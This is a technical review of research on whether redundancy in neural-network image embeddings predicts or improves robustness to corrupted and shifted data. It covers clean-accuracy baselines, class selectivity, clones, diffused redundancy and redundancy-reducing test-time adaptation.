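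Redundancy also needs to be compared with confidence on the same images. The most useful test would be to fit one model that predicts accuracy from ATC alone and another that uses both ATC and *R*, then compare their errors on held-out corruptions. Even if redundancy alone is worse than ATC, it could be worth measuring if it helps detect some of the confident mistakes that ATC misses.

The test should include changes in the class mix, which also affects *R*. Deng and colleagues tested their scores this way by making some classes of ImageNet-C much rarer than others. Average confidence tracked accuracy throughout, but the nuclear norm and SoftmaxCorr became less reliable once the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one.

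No published study seems to have tested whether a redundancy score can estimate accuracy on unlabelled data, though three papers from 2026 come close. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that most estimates from one of its methods, which uses the class frequencies in the training data as a reference, were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and Yin, 2026) trains an evaluator on a pool of reference models so that it can assess new models without labels. The work closest to redundancy is *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hazratian and Zia, 2026), which links each clean image to its nearest neighbours in the embedding and computes scores from the shape of the resulting graph. It uses the scores to choose between saved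 versions of a model before any shifted data arrive.

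## Are models with less redundant embeddings more robust?

Nobody has shown that models with less redundant embeddings are more robust. They are sometimes more accurate on clean images, but most comparisons between models test only clean images. Two studies also tested corrupted images. One changed how strongly features respond to particular classes, which is not the same as changing their redundancy. The other found that the geometry of an embedding predicted how well a network performed on new classes, but not on corrupted images.

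### Clean accuracy is the score to beat

Networks that do well on clean images usually do well on corrupted ones too. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compared accuracy on clean and foggy CIFAR-10 images, and every type of network it tested fell on the same line. To be useful, a redundancy score therefore has to predict differences in corrupted accuracy that clean accuracy doesn't.

Wenzel and colleagues found that clean accuracy was the best predictor available from ordinary test data, and they adjusted their other measures for it. For each pair of ordinary and shifted datasets, they fitted a line that predicts accuracy under shift from clean accuracy. They then computed the rank correlation between each measure and the models' deviations from that line.

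Suppose model A has a clean accuracy of 94% and model B has 92%, and the line predicts that they will score 75% and 71% on corrupted images. If A scores 74% and B scores 73%, their deviations are −1 and +2 points. A makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images, but B is more robust than its clean accuracy suggests. If low redundancy makes models robust, B should have the less redundant embedding, and the same pattern should appear across many models.

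Clean accuracy is a less reliable guide to accuracy under natural shifts. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy under shift rose clearly with clean accuracy for only some pairs of datasets. In other pairs, models with almost the same clean accuracy differed widely under shift, every model failed, or there was no visible relationship. They never saw higher clean accuracy systematically go with lower accuracy under shift, so they still recommended maximising clean accuracy. The only better predictor was accuracy on other shifted datasets for the same task, which requires more labelled data.

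Later work has found exceptions. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports cases where models that were more accurate on ordinary data were less accurate under shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows one way this can happen, using handwritten digits whose colour usually matches their label. When some training labels were wrong and the networks fitted them perfectly, networks with higher accuracy on the original distribution had lower accuracy on digits whose colour was a less reliable cue. When the labels were correct or training stopped early, the two accuracies rose together as usual.

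The upward trend may also be partly due to how researchers build and pool their test sets. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies coherent groups of images within standard benchmarks for which the trend does not hold. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many benchmarks don't include the shifts that would lower the accuracy of models that rely on misleading cues.

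A more recent test, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), changed how labels were distributed across data sources. It found no strong correlation between accuracy on the worst-served group before and after the change. But it compared five runs with different random seeds, which may be too similar to reveal a trend.

Most of these exceptions depend on misleading cues. Fog and noise make images harder to recognize but don't specifically reverse those cues, so clean accuracy remains the baseline on corruption benchmarks.

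### Redundancy and accuracy on clean images

The widest comparison of redundancy itself used only clean images. Zollikofer and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with seven existing self-supervised methods, which learn from unlabelled images, and with their own method, SSLPM. SSLPM trains a second network to predict hidden features from visible ones, and trains the main network to make this prediction difficult. They trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and measured how accurately a linear classifier could label test images from each embedding.

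Across methods, linear redundancy had no detectable relationship with accuracy on CIFAR-10 (*p* = 0.79) or CIFAR-100 (*p* = 0.93). On ImageNet-100, less redundant embeddings were more accurate (*p* < 0.05 for both linear and non-linear redundancy).

With only eight methods, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate relationship on the CIFAR sets could easily have gone undetected. The seven existing methods also had very similar accuracies on CIFAR-10, between 90.4% and 93.0%.

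The link was clearer among different versions of the same method. Zollikofer and colleagues varied the strength of the redundancy penalty in SSLPM and in Barlow Twins, an existing method that penalises correlations between features. For both methods and on all three datasets, versions with lower linear redundancy were more accurate (*p* < 0.01). But the result depended on the measure of redundancy. When they measured the same networks by average absolute covariance or non-linear redundancy instead, accuracy seemed to peak at an intermediate level.

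Zollikofer and colleagues also point out that every method that beat SSLPM had a less redundant embedding. They name BYOL, Barlow Twins, VICReg and NNCLR, and conclude that good methods reduce redundancy even without being designed to. However, Barlow Twins and VICReg are designed to reduce it, as the same paper explains elsewhere. NNCLR beat SSLPM on only one dataset, by 79.22% to 79.17%, which is well within the variation between SSLPM runs. The remaining method, BYOL, was ahead of SSLPM by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100 but 3 points behind on ImageNet-100.

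Yavuz and Yanikoglu report a stronger relationship, again on data from the same distribution as the training images. They trained networks with one hidden layer on seven datasets, running 96 trials for each of two ways of choosing the settings. On the MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, nearly all the accurate networks had a coupling-matrix index below 0.01, and networks above 0.012 generalised poorly. Some of the digits were rotated or had noisy backgrounds, but the training digits were altered in the same way, so this did not test robustness to distribution shift.

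The trials included learning rates from one millionth to 1, and networks probably learn very little at many of these rates. The index may mostly separate training runs that worked from runs that failed. This would be useful for tuning a network, but it wouldn't show that redundancy matters among networks that have all trained well. On CIFAR-100, where most of these small networks reached only 15% to 22% accuracy, accuracy had no clear relationship with the index.

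A second experiment suggests the opposite. Yavuz and Yanikoglu trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-100, using all 25 combinations of five widths from 768 to 6,144 features. The most accurate network, with 4,608 features in each layer, reached 38.0%, compared with 34% to 35% for the smallest networks. When the first layer was this wide, its index rose throughout training and often ended between 1.0 and 1.2, about a hundred times the 0.01 threshold. When the first layer was narrow, its index stayed near zero.

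The embedding of these networks is the second hidden layer, whose index was much lower, rarely above 0.25. Width changed along with redundancy, so the experiment can't show that redundancy improved accuracy. But it does show that the network with the lowest index isn't always the best. Yavuz and Yanikoglu suggest that some redundancy may help by filtering out irrelevant variation, although they didn't test this.

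### Changing class selectivity

An older experiment did use corruption benchmarks, and it changed the networks deliberately instead of comparing whatever training had produced. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, studied how strongly each feature favours one class. They measured this with a selectivity index:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

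Here $\mu_{max}$ is the feature's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average activation for all the other classes. A feature that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has an index of 0.5. The index is 0 for a feature that responds equally to every class and 1 for a feature that responds to only one.

To control selectivity, they added a term to the training loss:

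$$loss = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha \, \overline{SI}$$

$\overline{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the network. Training minimises the loss, so a positive α encourages selective features and a negative α discourages them. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks at each setting, using ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

Lower selectivity made both types of network more accurate on corrupted images. On Tiny ImageNet-C, the average gain over all corruption types and severities was as much as 4%. Accuracy also improved on CIFAR-10-C.

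Lower selectivity could raise corrupted accuracy partly by raising clean accuracy, so Leavitt and Morcos also divided each network's corrupted accuracy by its clean accuracy. Lower selectivity still improved this ratio on 12 of the 15 corruption types in Tiny ImageNet-C and on 15 of the 19 in CIFAR-10-C.

This control is weaker than the adjustment by Wenzel and colleagues. If corrupted accuracy were always 20 points below clean accuracy, a network that scores 50% on clean images would have a ratio of 30/50, or 0.60, and one that scores 60% would have a ratio of 40/60, or 0.67. The second network would have a higher ratio even though both are exactly on the line relating clean to corrupted accuracy.

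Leavitt and Morcos measured dimensionality by counting the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance in each layer's activations on clean images. Less selective networks had higher dimensionality, which fits the idea that less redundant networks are more robust. This difference appeared throughout ResNet-20, but in ResNet-18 it appeared only up to the ninth layer, well before the embedding.

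Selectivity also differs from redundancy. Ten features that each respond to a different one of ten equally common classes are perfectly selective, yet the correlation between any two of them is only −0.11. Two identical features that respond equally to every class have a selectivity of 0 and a correlation of 1. The training term changed selectivity directly and dimensionality as a side effect, so the experiment doesn't show whether selectivity or dimensionality affected robustness.

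Leavitt and Morcos attribute the gain to the network spreading information about each class over more features, which dilutes the damage from corruption. That could be an argument *for* redundancy, since several features would then carry information about the same class.

Although lower selectivity helped against some kinds of disturbance, it made networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause a mistake. A small change in the input changed the output more in less selective networks than in more selective ones.

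### Variation within a class

Differences between classes contribute to the mean squared correlation *R*, because it comes from the total covariance matrix, which has two parts:

$$\Sigma_{total} = \Sigma_{between} + \Sigma_{within}$$

Within-class dimensionality leaves out the first part. It counts the directions in which images of one class differ from each other, for example by applying the participation ratio to the embeddings of dogs alone. An embedding can be highly redundant by one standard and not at all by the other, as two invented cases with 512 features show:

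| Embedding | *R* over all images | Participation ratio over all images | Participation ratio within a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten widely separated class means, plus slight independent noise in every feature | 0.11 | 9 | 512 |
| 512 classes, each with one feature that only its own images activate, by varying amounts | almost 0 | about 511 | 1 |

In the ten-class embedding, the redundancy comes from the class means. Within a class, only noise remains, and it spreads equally in all directions. The participation ratio ignores how small this noise is. In the 512-class embedding, different features are almost uncorrelated, but the dogs differ from one another only in how strongly they activate the dog feature.

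In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether within-class dimensionality predicts how well a network transfers to new classes. They trained several types of network on CIFAR-10, with four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), three random seeds and two optimisers. To measure transfer, they froze each network, trained a new linear classifier on its embeddings of images from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and recorded the classifier's accuracy.

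Networks with a higher participation ratio within classes transferred better. Networks with a higher *effective dimension*, a related count that gives more weight to the images that matter most for separating the classes, also transferred better. Clean accuracy predicted transfer only weakly and inconsistently.

All these networks were between 88% and 95% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, which partly controls for clean accuracy. Some control is essential because untrained networks have very high within-class dimensionality but generalise poorly, so more dimensions help only among networks that have already learned the task.

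The study also included the average absolute covariance between features over all images, which is closer to the redundancy scores. It predicted transfer much worse than the within-class measures. But Chou and colleagues didn't standardise the features first, so doubling every activation would quadruple this score without changing any correlation. The weak result therefore doesn't show whether *R* would have predicted transfer better.

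### Why compressed classes transfer badly

The theory that Chou and colleagues use explains why high dimensionality within classes is a disadvantage on the original task. It asks how far one could shrink the embedding by projecting it onto random directions and still have an even chance of separating the classes with a linear boundary. The smallest number of directions is

$$N_{crit} = \frac{P \, D_{eff}}{\Psi_{eff} \, (1 + R_{eff}^{-2})}$$

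*P* is the number of classes and $D_{eff}$ is the effective dimension. $R_{eff}$ is the effective radius, which is the spread of a class compared with the distance to its centre, and is unrelated to the redundancy score *R*. The utility, $\Psi_{eff}$, ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a network compresses its classes without making them easier to separate. A lower effective dimension reduces $N_{crit}$, so the original classes become easier to tell apart.

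The price appears when the classes change. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, offers two sets of ImageNet weights for many networks, and the newer set (v2) is more accurate on ImageNet. These are the figures for one of them, a RegNet:

| | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 11.06 | 8.60 |
| Utility | 0.933 | 0.909 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Accuracy on car models | 53.9% | 40.6% |
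| Accuracy on aircraft models | 42.8% | 25.9% |
| Accuracy on pet breeds | 92.3% | 93.1% |

If the effective radius were 1 for both, separating two classes would take about 11.9 directions with v1 and 9.5 with v2. The newer weights make ImageNet's classes easier to separate but seem to discard details that distinguish one car from another. Pet breeds are an exception, perhaps because ImageNet's classes include many dog breeds.

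Chou and colleagues compared the two sets of weights for each of 20 networks on nine new datasets. They predicted that the set with the higher effective dimension and utility would transfer better, and made no prediction when the two sets were too close on these measures. Their results table includes predictions for 14 networks, which were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time, according to the paper.

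That contrast makes the method look better than it is. The 37% appears to cover all 180 comparisons, although it would be lower, about 32%, on the same 126. More seriously, the method chose v1 for 13 of the 14 networks. Always choosing v1, without measuring anything, would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The method beats that rule only because it correctly favoured v2 for one network, a WideResNet.

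The two sets of weights also come from different training recipes, which could affect both dimensionality and transfer. The CIFAR-10 experiments are therefore better evidence for the link.

### The link disappears on corrupted images

Chou and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, which has the same classes, so each network could use its original classifier. Here, clean accuracy was the strongest predictor of performance, though not always a reliable one. The link between compressed classes and poor generalisation did not hold under corruption.

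This difference makes sense because recognising new classes may require details that the original task never used, such as the shape of a headlight, whereas recognising a foggy car as a car requires only that its embedding stays on the right side of the decision boundary. A network that gave every clean car the same embedding could not tell car models apart, but it might still recognise cars well in fog.

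The range of clean accuracy matters more here than it did for transfer. The networks range from 88% to 95% accurate, so even without corruption the worst makes more than twice as many errors as the best (12% versus 5%). Clean accuracy could therefore predict much of the variation in accuracy under corruption.

Differences in width between architectures also make such comparisons harder. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) therefore compares each model mainly with its own baseline when measuring effective rank (another count of the directions an embedding uses) on clean and damaged scans.

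No single one of these studies measured *R*, tested the same models on corrupted images and adjusted for clean accuracy with a fitted line. Chou and colleagues have most of what is needed for such a test. For each combination of architecture and optimiser, their settings give 48 networks with embeddings of the same width, and their code is public. Computing *R* for those networks on clean images and comparing it with their deviations from the fitted line on CIFAR-10-C would test the claim directly.

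## When does redundancy help a network?

Redundancy helps a network when several features carry the same information but have separate errors. Experiments on clean images support this, but hardly anyone has tested it on corrupted images, where features may share errors.

### How much error averaging removes

Suppose *n* features all estimate the same quantity, such as how dog-like an image is. Each estimate has an error with mean 0 and variance *s*², and the errors of any two features have a correlation of *r*. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances, which here means *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Taking the mean divides the sum by *n* and its variance by *n*², so the error variance of the mean is

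$$\frac{n s^2 + n(n-1) r s^2}{n^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

The table gives this variance as a multiple of *s*²:

| Number of features | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 1 |

If the errors of 100 features have a correlation of only 0.1, the variance of their average is about 11 times as large as it would be with independent errors. Averaging these features reduces the variance about as much as averaging nine independent ones, and even a million would reduce it no more than ten independent ones. Averaging exact copies does not reduce the variance at all, because their errors are the same.

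### Shared signal and shared noise

A correlation-based score can't tell whether features move together because they carry the same signal or because they have the same errors. Let each feature be the sum of a signal common to all of them, noise common to all of them, and noise of its own. The correlation between any two features is then

$$\frac{V_{signal} + V_{shared}}{V_{signal} + V_{shared} + V_{own}}$$

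where each *V* is a variance. The signal and the shared noise enter this formula in exactly the same way, but they have opposite effects on the mean of 100 features:

| | Signal | Shared noise | Own noise | Correlation | *R* | Signal-to-noise ratio of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 33 |
| Stronger signal | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 100 |
| Added shared noise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

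A stronger signal and shared noise both raise the mean squared correlation *R* from 0.06 to 0.25. The stronger signal triples the signal-to-noise ratio, while the shared noise nearly destroys the signal.

He and colleagues explain why corruption raises redundancy by a common shift in the features, which is shared noise in this sense. The shift doesn't always reduce accuracy. If fog raises half of the features and lowers the other half by the same amount, a plain average cancels the shift, yet *R* still goes up. The effect on accuracy depends on the weights in the network's last layer, which training on clean images may not have adjusted for fog.

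### Random subsets of a wide network

Doimo and colleagues tested whether wide networks contain features that carry the same signal but have separate errors. They trained a fully connected network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and Wide-ResNet-28 networks to classify CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The embedding had 1,024 features for CIFAR-100 and 512 for the other two tasks. They then kept a random subset of the features, set the rest to zero and measured the test error without retraining. They did this for 500 random subsets of each size.

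Above a critical size, a random subset of features did about as well as a complete network with an embedding of the same size. Its excess error, measured against a large ensemble of networks, fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of features, so quadrupling the subset roughly halved the excess error. Below the critical size, the error fell faster because each extra feature still added new information. The critical size was about 50 features for the digits, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, although the paper's appendix gives 64 and 128 for the two CIFAR sets.

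Doimo and colleagues call a subset above the critical size a clone. If 100 features make a clone, the CIFAR-10 embedding can hold about five clones. A linear regression on the features in a clone could reconstruct the whole embedding almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated. Nearly uncorrelated errors correspond to an *r* close to 0 in the averaging formula, where the standard deviation of the mean also falls with the square root of *n*.

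The uncorrelated errors are stronger evidence of averaging than the matching rates, which do not prove it because the share of misclassified images need not be proportional to that standard deviation. Doimo and colleagues cite earlier work in which the error of networks trained without weight decay fell in inverse proportion to their width.

Clones appeared only under certain conditions:

- **Weight decay.** In a network of the same width trained without it, the reconstruction errors stayed correlated throughout training, and the excess error did not follow the square-root rule.
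- **Zero training error.** The CIFAR-10 network reached this after about 160 of its 200 training epochs, and its larger subsets did so within about 20 more.
- **Enough width before the last layer.** Widening only the last layer of a narrow network did not reduce its error. Widening the earlier layers produced clones even when the embedding stayed at 128 features.

Clones require zero training error. Doimo and colleagues widened a ResNet-50 to 8,192 features, four times the usual number, but it still misclassified about 8% of its ImageNet training images and showed none of the signs of clones. The ordinary ResNet-50, which provides much of the evidence on ImageNet-C, probably has no clones either, so the CIFAR results are no reason to think that redundancy protects it.

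Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, presents clones as a reason why very large networks can avoid overfitting. Once a network has enough features to fit its training data, additional features copy what it has already learned instead of fitting spurious correlations. This explanation concerns generalisation to new images of the same kind, and all the test images were clean. Doimo and colleagues believe that the ability to form independent copies is a fair proxy for robustness, but they didn't test robustness.

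### Diffused redundancy

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, also kept random subsets of features, but they trained a new linear classifier on each subset. They took networks trained on ImageNet and measured how accurately these classifiers could label images from other datasets. Their measure, diffused redundancy, is the share of features one can drop at random while keeping a chosen fraction δ of the full embedding's accuracy:

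$$DR = 1 - \frac{f_{min}}{D}$$

Here *D* is the number of features and $f_{min}$ is the smallest subset size that reaches the target on average, over five random subsets of each size tried.

With δ at 90%, the values for the 2,048 features of ResNet-50 were:

| Dataset | Classes | Diffused redundancy | Features needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.9 | about 205 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 37 | 0.9 | about 205 |
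| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.5 | about 1,024 |
| Flowers | 102 | 0.2 | about 1,638 |

The same network's embedding can be very redundant for one task and not for another. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more features, but redundancy differs greatly between CIFAR-100 and Flowers, which have almost the same number of classes.

A subset of features that keeps 90% of the full embedding's accuracy can still make many more errors. If the full embedding is 90% accurate, the subset can be only 81% accurate, which nearly doubles the error rate from 10% to 19%. When Nanda and colleagues dropped features, accuracy fell mainly in a few classes. In a ten-class task, an average loss of five points could mean that one class loses 50 points and the others lose nothing.

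In text embeddings, too, the value of extra features depends on the task. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, shortened the embeddings of several language models by keeping only the first few features. Choosing features at random gave similar results. With gte-Qwen2, which has 3,584 features, eight were enough for classification with minimal loss. In document retrieval, even keeping 512 features lowered scores by about 1.5 points. Most of the classification tasks had only two classes, which a single well-chosen direction can in principle separate. Retrieval depends on fine differences between texts.

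An embedding can have high diffused redundancy without containing clones. ResNet-50 had a diffused redundancy of 0.9 on CIFAR-10 in these experiments, even though Doimo and colleagues found no clones in much wider versions of the same network on ImageNet. The new classifier only needs enough information for an easier task. The dropped features may be unnecessary for that task and still lack the independent errors that would make averaging them helpful.

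Some features may also be much harder to replace than others. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that removing the neurons in the top 10% by weight size from ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about chance. Retraining did not restore the accuracy, although it did when neurons from any other weight range were removed. An average over random subsets can hide such differences.

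Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had more diffused redundancy than ordinary ones. However, the training changed both redundancy and resistance to attacks, so one need not have caused the other. Resistance to attacks is also a poor predictor of resistance to corruption, since the two moved in opposite directions in the selectivity experiments by Leavitt and Morcos.

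The other result comes from ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs on which models are usually less accurate than on the original test set. Dropping the extra features left the gap in accuracy between the two sets about the same, whereas the gap should have widened if those features gave special protection against this shift. The extra features seem to have helped equally on both sets. However, new photographs are a much milder shift than heavy noise or blur.

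### Is there a best level of redundancy?

If too little redundancy leaves no backup and too much wastes capacity, the best level might lie in between. Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025), in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, propose this as a general principle. They define redundancy as the distance between the joint distribution of the features and the distribution the features would have if they were independent. For their experiments they use a simpler version, spectral redundancy:

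$$R_{spec} = 1 - \frac{r_{eff}}{D}, \qquad r_{eff} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the embedding's variance along the *k*-th principal direction. The effective rank $r_{eff}$, like the participation ratio, runs from 1 if a single direction carries all the variance to *D* if every direction carries the same amount.

The mathematics doesn't establish that a best level of redundancy exists. One theorem assumes that the reconstruction error falls and then rises as redundancy increases. Another relies on two bounds, one on the harm from low redundancy and one on the harm from high redundancy, but it reverses the inequalities in the supporting lemmas. Those lemmas put only an upper limit on the error caused by a lack of redundancy, so they allow the error to be lowest at zero redundancy.

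Bi and colleagues trained a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of images, in four runs with different penalties on spectral redundancy. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings of CIFAR-100 images.

| Penalty weight | Spectral redundancy | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 35.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.96 | 36.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 41.4% |
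| 500 | 0.19 | 39.6% |

(The weights come from the paper's table. Its plot labels two of them 100 and 1,000 instead of 0.01 and 0.001.)

The evidence that an intermediate level of redundancy is best is the 1.8-point difference in accuracy between the last two runs. The first two runs differ by 0.7 points despite having the same measured redundancy, so factors other than redundancy affect accuracy noticeably, and no runs were repeated to show by how much. The penalty was also 50,000 times as strong in the last run as in the third, which could have interfered with learning in other ways. The evidence that extreme redundancy is harmful is stronger, because both runs with clearly reduced redundancy were over three points more accurate than both runs with a redundancy of 0.96.

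Other results on clean images are mixed. Zollikofer and colleagues also saw accuracy peak at an intermediate level of redundancy by two of their three measures, but Yavuz and Yanikoglu mostly found that networks with a low coupling-matrix index were the most accurate. Bi and colleagues expect their principle to hold mainly for networks that learn by reconstructing data, and accept that those that learn by telling images apart may do better with minimal redundancy. They didn't test any of the models on corrupted images, where a lack of redundancy should matter most.

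### Redundant information about the label

Another approach counts only overlap in what the features reveal about the label. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon invariants*, use mutual information, written *I*, which is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For features $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and a label *Y*, they define an average degree of redundancy and an average degree of vulnerability:

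$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(X;Y)}, \qquad \bar v = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y \mid X_{-i})}{I(X;Y)}$$

*X* stands for all the features together, and $X_{-i}$ for all except feature *i*. Roughly, $\bar r$ is the number of features that each carry a typical piece of label information on their own, and $\bar v$ is the number of features whose loss would destroy it. If three features are perfect copies of the label, $\bar r$ is 3 and $\bar v$ is 0. If the label instead depends on whether two random bits match, neither bit is informative alone and both are needed, so $\bar r$ is 0 and $\bar v$ is 2.

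They measured both quantities in a small classifier of handwritten digits whose three main layers had five neurons each. The degree of redundancy rose sharply in the first epoch of training and was higher in later layers, while vulnerability fell. They conjecture that more redundant encodings could be more robust to small variations in the input and so help the network generalise. They measured redundancy on the training images and did not vary the input, so the experiment doesn't test the conjecture.

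These measures ignore overlap that has nothing to do with the label, which is an improvement on correlations. They still can't separate copies with independent errors from copies with the same errors. Suppose a label has two equally likely values and each of three features matches it 80% of the time:

| | Same errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Label information in one feature | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |
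| Label information in all three | 0.28 bits | 0.59 bits |
| Degree of redundancy | 3 | 1.4 |
| Degree of vulnerability | 0 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 80% | 90% |

The features with the same errors are more redundant and less vulnerable, but they are also less accurate. They protect the network against losing a feature, since the other two contain all of its information, but not against noise that reaches all three. Comparing redundancy is therefore informative only if the total label information is similar. In the digit network, the total label information was probably close to its maximum by the end of training, when accuracy on the training images was 99.9%, so the high redundancy there reflects shared signal.

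A later version of the paper, which renames the measures "Shannon observables", adds tests in which neurons are removed. Removing neurons with higher vulnerability reduced accuracy more. Training with dropout, which switches off random neurons, lowered vulnerability and made the network more resistant to later removals. These results support the link between redundancy and robustness to neuron removal, but robustness to corrupted images is a different property.

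### Dropping features under corruption

A limited search found no study that directly tests this by dropping random features from a network and measuring its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. *MID-L* (2025) includes CIFAR-10-C in its evaluation of a layer that uses only some of its neurons for each input, but the layer learns which neurons to use rather than choosing them at random. On clean CIFAR-10 images, learned selection was 2.8 points more accurate than random selection with the same share of active neurons, so results for learned selection may not apply to random selection.

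*Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) compares small networks of different sizes at telling the digit 4 from the digit 9. A network of size 64 outperformed one of size 24 at every level of Gaussian noise. With a random square of each image blacked out, the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.847 at size 24, 0.860 at size 48 and 0.862 at size 64. The paper attributes the improvement with size to a more redundant representation, but the experiment varied size, which can also help in other ways.

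The method of Doimo and colleagues would need little change to measure how redundancy affects accuracy under corruption. One could take their wide CIFAR-10 network, keep random subsets of its features of different sizes, and measure the error of each subset on clean images and at every severity of CIFAR-10-C. By the averaging formula, going from 100 to 400 features cuts the error variance by 75% if the errors are independent, but by only 6% if they have a correlation of 0.1. So if corruption adds mostly shared errors, the benefit of extra features should level off sooner as severity increases. If it adds mostly independent errors, extra features should improve accuracy more on corrupted images than on clean ones.

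## Does reducing redundancy at test time improve accuracy?

Reducing redundancy at test time usually improves accuracy, but the size of the gain depends on the network. In networks without batch normalisation, it has raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by about 20 points. In a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation, re-estimating the normalisation statistics produces nearly all of the reported gain on corrupted images, and reducing redundancy adds only 0.2 to 1.5 points. It is unclear whether the drop in redundancy causes the improvement in accuracy.

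### One update of S-FRET

S-FRET, the simpler of the two methods that You and colleagues propose, uses the FRET score itself as the loss. With a ResNet-18, one update goes as follows:

1. The network computes embeddings for a batch of 128 test images, which gives a table of 128 rows and 512 columns, and predicts their labels.
2. S-FRET computes the FRET score, which is the total overlap between the columns.
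3. Backpropagation finds how each adjustable weight affects this score, and one step of gradient descent changes the weights to reduce it.

The model makes its predictions before each update, so the update helps only with later images. On ImageNet-C, the model adapts to each corruption type separately, with 391 batches per type. On the CIFAR sets, one model goes through all 15 types in sequence, with 79 batches of each.

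If two columns have a positive cosine *c*, the gradient of that cosine with respect to the first column is

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial z_1} = \frac{\tilde z_2 - c\,\tilde z_1}{\lVert z_1 \rVert}$$

where the tilde marks columns scaled to length 1. A step against this gradient turns the first column away from the second. Suppose two features have the values (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) on two images, so their cosine is 0.96. If the columns could move freely, a step of size 0.5 would change them to about (0.49, 0.88) and (0.88, 0.49) and reduce the cosine to 0.85. Each feature becomes stronger on the image where it was already stronger and weaker on the other.

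This can lower the score without lowering any correlation, because the score is computed without subtracting each feature's mean. Independent features with exponential distributions have an overlap of 0.5, but the average overlap would be about 0.1 if each feature were active on a random 10% of images, always with the same value. S-FRET may therefore make a ResNet's features sparser as well as less correlated, and the sparsity could help separate classes for reasons unrelated to redundancy.

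### What S-FRET adds to re-estimation

You and colleagues report these accuracies for ResNet-18 at severity 5, in percent:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 50.80 | 31.01 | 14.70 |
| Re-estimated statistics only | 73.65 | 48.30 | 27.59 |
| S-FRET | 74.63 | 48.53 | 29.10 |
| Tent | 76.36 | 50.79 | 35.39 |
| EATA | 73.70 | 50.71 | 39.19 |
| G-FRET | 77.26 | 51.06 | 36.79 |

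EATA is a version of Tent that selects which images to learn from, and G-FRET is the more elaborate of the two redundancy methods.

S-FRET gains 23.83, 17.52 and 14.40 points over the source model. (The paper's text gives the first figure as 22.84, which doesn't match its table and is almost exactly the gain from re-estimation alone.) Re-estimation accounts for 96%, 99% and 90% of these gains. The redundancy loss adds the remaining 0.98, 0.23 and 1.51 points, while Tent adds 2.71, 2.49 and 7.80.

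Re-estimation is therefore the right baseline for S-FRET. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) also uses it as the baseline for Tent and EATA on CIFAR-10-C, because it involves no gradient steps.

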